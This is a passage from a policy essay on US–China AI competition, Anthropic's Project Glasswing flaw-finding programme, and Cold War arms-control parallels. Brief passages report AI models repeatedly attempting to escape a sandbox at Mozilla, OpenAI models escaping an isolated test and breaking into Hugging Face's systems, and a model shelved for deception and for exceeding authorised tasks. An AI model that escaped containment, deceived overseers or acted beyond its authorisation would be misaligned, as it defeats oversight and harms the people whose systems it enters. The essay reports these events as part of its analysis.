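All these measurements reflect US restrictions on chip sales. To estimate how much of the lead the controls produce, we need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If Chinese buyers took the same share of Nvidia's compute in 2026, they would get the equivalent of roughly five million H100s, five to seven times what Huawei will make. This suggests that the controls have a very large effect on the lead.

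But Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that many chips. At the B300's rough price, five million H100-equivalents would cost about $80 billion. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chan therefore attributes China's chip shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't buy the chips to fill their data centres. The spending figures fit both explanations, which imply very different estimates of what the controls achieve.

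The estimated effect of the proposed H200 sales depends heavily on the baseline used for China's compute. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that selling 890,000 of the chips, the estimated maximum under the rules, would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the same shipment would only about double the compute that Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce that year. Either increase would be large enough to show that the controls restrict China's supply, but the benefit of refusing the sale differs greatly between the two.

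The timing of past models does little to show whether controls produce the lead. DeepSeek trained R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, mainly on Nvidia H800 chips that it had stockpiled before the rules tightened, according to Eye on China. A control can therefore take years to affect the models people see, and by then the methods, the rules and the supply of rented chips have all changed. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, nobody will be able to say with confidence whether the remote-access rule, the action against smugglers or the measures against distillation caused it, because all three will have begun at about the same time.

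## The 2026 test: giving defenders first use of a powerful model

Even a lead of a few months could protect people if defenders got a new model early and fixed the flaws it found before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model that it kept from the public. The results are the best evidence so far on whether a developer will use its lead for defence, and whether a few months are enough.

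### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme on 7 April. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

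Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could search their own systems and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. In the announcement, Anthropic called the new capabilities another reason for the US and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

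On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it announced wider access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Glasswing ran as a separate scheme for six months, until Anthropic moved its members into the least restricted tier of a larger programme for vetted security teams on 6 October.

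Each tier of that programme balances usefulness to defenders against the risk of misuse. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for teams approved for defensive work. They blocked none for teams that Anthropic had also approved to carry out authorised attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for those teams, the same number as without safeguards.

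OpenAI chose to admit more people sooner. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), it gave vetted defenders tiered access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and called its approach "controlled acceleration". Google was a Glasswing partner but also had its own repair tool, CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches for human researchers to check before they go to a project's maintainers. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, the tool had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, a choice that no government or industry body had made for them.

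### What Mozilla fixed in April

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most detailed results. It normally fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. In April it fixed 423, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by methods such as fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of odd input to make it crash). Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 310 bugs, nearly three-quarters of the total. One of the bugs was 20 years old. Of the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that normal activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

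Firefox runs web pages inside a restricted process called a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to do serious damage. The 180 flaws were therefore not 180 ready-made ways to take over a computer. Mozilla's logs also show that the models tried many times to escape through a route its engineers had closed off earlier, and that every attempt failed. Mozilla usually did not test whether an attacker could exploit a bug, because it wanted to spend the time finding and fixing more.

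Mozilla could act quickly because it had prepared with weaker models. After Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February, its engineers built a system around Claude Opus 4.6. The system gave each copy of the model a file to search and had it write and run a test to prove that a suspected bug was real. It also removed duplicates and passed the bugs to engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model. More than 100 people still had to contribute code and worked long days to keep up.

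Firefox is a favourable case because Mozilla controls the code, pays experienced engineers and can send updates directly to users' browsers. Few organisations that depend on vulnerable software have all three advantages.

### Why most flaws stayed open

In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The update gave more detailed figures for Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

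| Open-source flaws that Mythos Preview or reviewers rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without a full check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic said the figure was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so the typical wait was probably longer.

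Reporting flaws had become slower than finding them. Based on the sample that people had checked, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove serious. It had reported 530 in the six and a half weeks since the launch, or over a longer period if it started reporting before then. At that rate, just telling maintainers about all 3,900 would take at least 11 months.

By October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 through October. The larger number came from a survey of some of the partners, and neither number includes repairs. A month later, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had marked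 only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 entries but only 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

These numbers make the repair rate look worse than it was. Most entries in the ledger appear to be unverified candidates, since Anthropic had counted only 5,500 verified flaws from its open-source scanning. The 217 fixes are about 4% of those verified flaws. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's separate Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy.

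Still, Anthropic has not published the total number of repairs by its partners, which is the number most needed to judge the scheme. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but Anthropic could still publish the number of repairs, as Mozilla did.

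VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and presented this as a sign that the findings were underwhelming. But exploitation would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws early or if attackers had easier targets, so the figure is little help in estimating how much harm Glasswing prevented.

### How long the head start lasted

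Independent tests can roughly measure the adaptation buffer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take it over, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately left a route through it.

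Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat a second network that no earlier model had beaten. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly the same month, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's test cannot settle that point because it involves attacking a network rather than searching code. It does put Mythos Preview ahead, by weeks rather than months.

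Chinese open-weight models took longer. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

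One success in ten is not very reassuring, since an attacker can try again. AISI estimated that a full attempt with an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, costs about $46. Even if K3 costs several times as much, a criminal gang could afford ten attempts, though failed attempts might set off alarms on a real network.

K3 did much worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker hijack the target. The best American models succeeded with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, so the buffer for this skill had not ended by July.

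More general measurements suggest a delay of four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on short tasks, as CAISI also found, and it matched one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap in 2025 had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. AISI warned that the lag in earlier models might not predict how long others would take to match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

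The length of the buffer therefore depends on what counts as its end.

| Event that ends the head start | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A public American model completes The Last Ones | April 2026 | Weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public model of the same class | 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Anyone can download a model that has completed The Last Ones | Late July 2026 | Under 4 months |
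| Open-weight models match Mythos Preview, if Barry's lag applies | October to November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Many companies have similar models, by Anthropic's June forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

The public American models have safeguards, so criminals who use them have to get round blocks and risk losing their accounts. Downloaded models have no such protection, so the open-weight dates matter more for defence. The defenders' head start was also slightly longer than the table shows, because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

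Chip controls can explain only part of this buffer. They did nothing to delay OpenAI, whose model came within weeks. They may have helped to delay Moonshot, and K3's weak results are what supporters of the controls would expect. But partners had early use of Mythos Preview because Anthropic withheld it from general release. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone immediately, partners would have had no head start, however few chips China had.

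### Patches that nobody has installed

A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to write a patch for most flaws. By convention, the software industry publishes details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A flaw patched in two weeks would therefore become public about two months after its discovery, well within the buffer. Everyone who runs the software must install the patch by then, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

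Users have sound reasons to hesitate before installing patches. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that administrators have to check each patch for such problems while keeping their systems running. Patches written by AI can also introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how little time defenders may have. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia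 Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

The PHP flaws were still in software that most of the web relies on more than six months after Glasswing began. Website owners had days to install the fixes once they were released, and giving researchers a head start in finding flaws did not give owners more time. The absence of mass attacks suggests that a fast response can still work. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses the flaws as part of a month of critical disclosures that some people called "Black October". He takes reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working,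 because more people are trying to patch the internet. He also expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

Glasswing's results agree with Commey's illustrative model, in which speeding up repairs helped defenders more than slowing attackers did. Anthropic reached a similar view in June, writing that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed.

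Defenders who spent 2026 preparing for models like Mythos Preview now have to prepare for considerably better ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody had deliberately built a route through it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions would be harder to misuse.

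### Defenders without access

Glasswing began with organisations that already had strong security teams. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast them with hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old equipment and struggle to hire specialists. Access to a model does little for a hospital with no staff to supervise the model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme to decide who needs help most, turn models into tools suited to each kind of organisation, and send engineers to install them. An American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and patch security flaws in hospitals.

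This is a fair criticism of Glasswing's limits, but there was a practical reason to choose large software makers. When Microsoft or Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that never had access to the model. Chinese users of Linux or Firefox benefit too, so these fixes are some evidence of a defensive purpose.

The June expansion brought in some of the missing sectors, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos partly because of a shortage of compute. More chips would therefore have helped American defenders even without delaying any rival.

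### The June ban on foreign users

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

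The government's stated concern was cybersecurity. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that it was responding to a vulnerability that, by Anthropic's account, was common in many openly available models. They write that the government also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar risks, less than two weeks after the White House set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. According to a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company then restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations". The notice does not mention foreign organizations.

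A government that feared misuse had some reason to act quickly, since foreign criminals could have used the public model. But the directive applied equally to criminals, British hospitals and German power companies. The way Anthropic had to comply also stopped American defenders from using the models.

The ban did more lasting damage to allies' confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the US has shown it can withdraw that access within days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions on allies could increase their reliance on the country the US is trying to stay ahead of. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the immediate danger is limited, since most successful intrusions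 still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, that can be fixed without a frontier model.

The episode weakens the version of the defensive-lead argument in which a coalition of democracies shares the benefits of an American lead. OpenAI has proposed extending its own access programme to allied partners over time, but a company can do this only while its government allows it.

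### Possible military use

None of the launch partners was a military or intelligence agency, but Anthropic's announcements did not name the roughly 40 other initial participants or the 150 that joined in June. The company said at the launch it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. An Anthropic official later said the talks would continue because government agencies play a critical role in both cyber defence and offence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat*.

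Anthropic was poorly placed to sell to the military that spring because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether it could have a say in how the Pentagon used Claude. President Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's services, the Pentagon ended its contract, and the defence secretary labelled the firm a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. The dispute makes it less likely that the military was using Mythos Preview extensively, but it doesn't rule out use by intelligence agencies or through other companies.

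The public record cannot settle the matter, because it covers only the flaws that Anthropic and its partners chose to report.

### Whether developers also slowed down

Amodei wants a lead partly so that developers can pause for safety. Glasswing provides weak evidence that they will. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because, it wrote in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop such safeguards. A week later it launched Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready, but the company was clearly working to release a model of this class as soon as it could. It also launched Mythos 5 in June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and had reached Mythos 5.1 by October. It restricted access to each Mythos model but did not obviously pause in building the next one.

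OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

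The decision is evidence against the claim that a company in a close race cannot be cautious at all. OpenAI had strong American competitors, and the US was much less than two years ahead of China. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is also unclear whether the US lead over China was a reason for the delay. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from what the company believed was an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. After that, OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of releasing a model that strayed beyond its instructions, however close its competitors were.

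### Why biology may be harder

A defensive lead should help in software more than almost anywhere else. A model that finds a flaw can usually help fix it, a patch costs almost nothing to copy, and the first company to receive it can protect millions of users within days. Even so, defenders in 2026 fixed flaws more slowly than they found them, and open-weight models began to catch up within months.

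Vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines were first authorised in the US about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That is longer than any measured lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks since the start of 2025. If the lag in biology is similar, a government that started work only once a dangerous capability appeared would probably not finish before open-weight models had it too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to begin earlier, with surveillance for new pathogens as well as the DNA screening and stockpiles that Toner suggests.

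## What Cold War cases show about defensive leads and arms control

Project Glasswing is too recent to show how a rival government responds over several years to a lead that another country calls defensive. The Cold War provides longer records. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for more than four decades, and announced in 1983 that it would try to build a shield against Soviet missiles. Historians can now read some of what Soviet leaders and officials wrote about these policies at the time.

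### Why Moscow feared a shield

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each site. Each government relied on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which a nationwide missile defence on the other side could have taken away.

President Reagan proposed such a shield on 23 March 1983. In his speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars.

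The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied within days. He accused the US of wanting to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*. He also said that the ABM Treaty had inseparably linked offensive and defensive weapons.

A made-up example shows his reasoning. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 200. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 800 get through and the shield makes little difference. If the US attacks first and destroys 850, the shield can stop the remaining 150. An imperfect shield is therefore worth most to a country that strikes first.

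American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. In a 1983 US intelligence estimate quoted in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, they judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliatory strike.

The rest of Reagan's policy made the shield look more threatening to Moscow. About 80% of the speech dealt with rearming against the Soviet threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), and the US was about to station new missiles in Europe. Podvig writes that Moscow saw all this as one coordinated attempt to change the nuclear balance. Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion from Amodei's essays, in which he calls for both cyber defences and military superiority.

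### Reagan's offer to share

Reagan tried to reassure Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Reykjavik in October 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that the US had neither the ability nor the wish to strike first and shelter behind its missile defences. He offered a treaty under which both countries would scrap their offensive ballistic missiles and the US would share the benefits of those defences. As evidence of good faith, he recalled that the US had offered to give up its nuclear weapons when no other country had any.

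Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously. He said the US would not supply the Soviet Union with oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that giving away high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would drop the project if he thought the US would not share it. Reagan may well have meant it, but he had little more than two years left in office, and nobody expected a working shield by then.

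American export controls had therefore made an American promise harder to believe. Amodei's plan has the same problem, since it would deny China chips while offering it a share of AI's benefits. But an AI leader can share benefits a little at a time, as with the Firefox repairs. Reagan could not do this because his shield didn't exist.

*Cold War* (1986), the State Department's record of the last session at Reykjavik, shows how close Reagan and Gorbachev came to a deal. Both wanted to halve their strategic weapons within five years. The American text would have eliminated all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, and the Soviet text would have eliminated all strategic offensive arms by the same date. Gorbachev insisted that the US confine its research and testing of space-based defences to laboratories for the ten years to 1996. Reagan wanted to do whatever testing the ABM Treaty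 permitted. The two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted, and the leaders parted without an agreement.

The shield was not the only obstacle. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, Politburo notes show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research by 30 October. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan. The American military also opposed abolishing ballistic missiles, and presented huge estimates of the spending on conventional forces it would need to replace them.

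### The Soviet response to SDI

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for weapons in space. It wanted to be ready by 1995 to build a layered shield if one proved necessary. Podvig found that most of the projects were older than SDI, although the programmes look like the arms race that critics of a defensive lead predict. The defence industry had used SDI to win support for the projects, even though an official commission had concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

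After Reykjavik the Soviet government turned to cheaper ways of defeating a shield. Engineers worked on missiles that would burn their fuel faster, spin so that a laser could not heat one spot, or release better decoys. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so that it would become eight targets early in its flight. Other proposed weapons would have attacked the shield's satellites. Podvig argues that these plans, most of which the government never carried out, gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. In 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

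Historians disagree about whether SDI helped to end the Cold War. Some argue that it forced Soviet leaders to make concessions because they could not afford to compete. Yonas, who was the programme's first chief scientist, takes the milder view in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that it played some role. Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation. He finds no evidence that the Soviet response to SDI added substantially to the burden of military spending.

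Podvig's Soviet documents are valuable because, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes, the literature had relied almost entirely on American sources. Most of the documents come from the papers of one official who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. They are strong evidence about weapons programmes and their costs, but weaker evidence about what Gorbachev privately feared. They count heavily against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union.

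The case bears on the defensive-lead argument's premise 5, which weighs the gain from defences against the harm from mistrust. Mistrust delayed agreements, but it became manageable once Moscow knew it could defeat the shield cheaply. Some of the harm outlasted the Cold War. In 1990 the Soviet Union tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, and Russia tested it again in 2004, two years after the US left the ABM Treaty.

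China could also look for a cheap way to counter an American lead, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging data centres. The comparison with SDI is weaker in other ways. Moscow had years to study a shield that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas AI models already find software flaws. SDI was also a government programme with little civilian use, so a president could have traded it away. Private companies own the leading AI models and millions of customers use them for ordinary work, so both groups would resist a president who wanted to trade the models away.

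### Arms control under a monopoly and near parity

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all expect a large lead to help the US negotiate. The US has never had a larger lead in a major weapon than it did between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It tried to negotiate international control of nuclear technology in those years and failed.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling nuclear technology to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license or inspect the rest. The US would eventually give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the process began with a survey of Soviet resources. The US could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn after giving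 up very little.

Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators automatically. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the punishments went much further than the State Department report on which he based his plan. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the proposal to a card game. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies, and that the US was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

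The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring the US to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the US could use its monopoly to coerce other countries, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Ten members of the commission voted for the American plan in December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

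In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit strategic weapons by signing the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the US with about 1,710, but the US had roughly twice as many strategic warheads.

| | 1946 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear balance | Only the US had the bomb | Rough parity; each could destroy the other after being attacked |
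| What the deal required | International control of nuclear technology, then American disarmament | Limits on launchers and missile defences, with large arsenals left in place |
| How to check compliance | Inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Mainly satellites |
| Political relations | Getting rapidly worse | Improving |

The contrast is only moderate evidence against the claim that a lead makes agreement easier, because so much else had changed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined". The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

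A fairer American offer would probably have failed too. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

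Zaidi and Dafoe write that many US officials supported international control only weakly, partly because they thought the US nuclear monopoly gave them diplomatic power. This fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that a country with a large lead has less reason to accept a truce. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped to use the bomb as leverage, but turned towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that it was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

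The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives some support to the argument for a lead. The US had begun building a missile defence that Soviet leaders wanted to stop, so the American technical advantage gave them a reason to bargain. Their quarrel with China also gave them a reason to improve relations with Washington. An American lead had not prevented the two countries from banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the US had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000.

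By 1963, though, the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities. The record fits the idea that a country that is behind will accept limits once they no longer leave it open to coercion. If that is right, China might agree to limits while trailing the US by several months, but it would be much less likely to agree if it thought they would make a large American lead permanent.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious point at which this happens. If each improvement in AI remains useful, neither government may ever feel it has enough to stop.

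AI chips are also harder to count than missiles. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but they give only a rough idea of how many chips a data centre holds, as with the one at Horinger. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. A limit on chips would similarly leave developers free to do more with each chip, and they could do so quickly as methods improved.

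### What CoCom delayed

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the longest test of premise 3, that export controls lengthen the time before a capability spreads. The US and its allies formed it in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc, and disbanded it in 1994. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools.

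*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) concludes that Cold War export controls plausibly helped the West keep its technological lead, but that their effect is hard to separate from other causes. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging a policy he had helped to run, and he did not attribute the whole lead to it. The historian Philip Hanson thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the CIA later reported that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

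Moscow lobbied hard against the export controls, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. This is indirect evidence that the controls hurt the Soviet Union. Chinese developers' complaints about scarce chips are similar evidence about today's chip controls.

The most famous leak came to light in 1987, when American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union the advanced milling machinery to make these propellers. The propellers made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Soviet agents and buyers also evaded the controls through espionage, smuggling and purchases in third countries.

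A few good milling machines can make propellers for years, but a developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model, and better ones soon afterwards. Export controls can therefore slow a developer down even if some chips leak. Stolen model weights are more like the milling machines, because one copy is enough to run the model on whatever chips the thief has.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. AFSA describes a 1975 survey taken years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines were unused, and 85% of Soviet design offices still copied their drawings by hand on tracing paper. Soviet archives also show wasteful internal competition for restricted computers, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Cappiello gives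 the controls more credit in *Minding the Gap*, arguing that Western restrictions changed Soviet policy, and that the restrictions and the policy changes together widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated.

The biggest weakness in using CoCom to predict the effect of chip controls is that Soviet inefficiency may account for much of the two-to-five-year lead. If so, the same controls would gain less time against China, because Chinese companies absorb foreign technology quickly and improve on it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with language models.

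### How the allies disagreed

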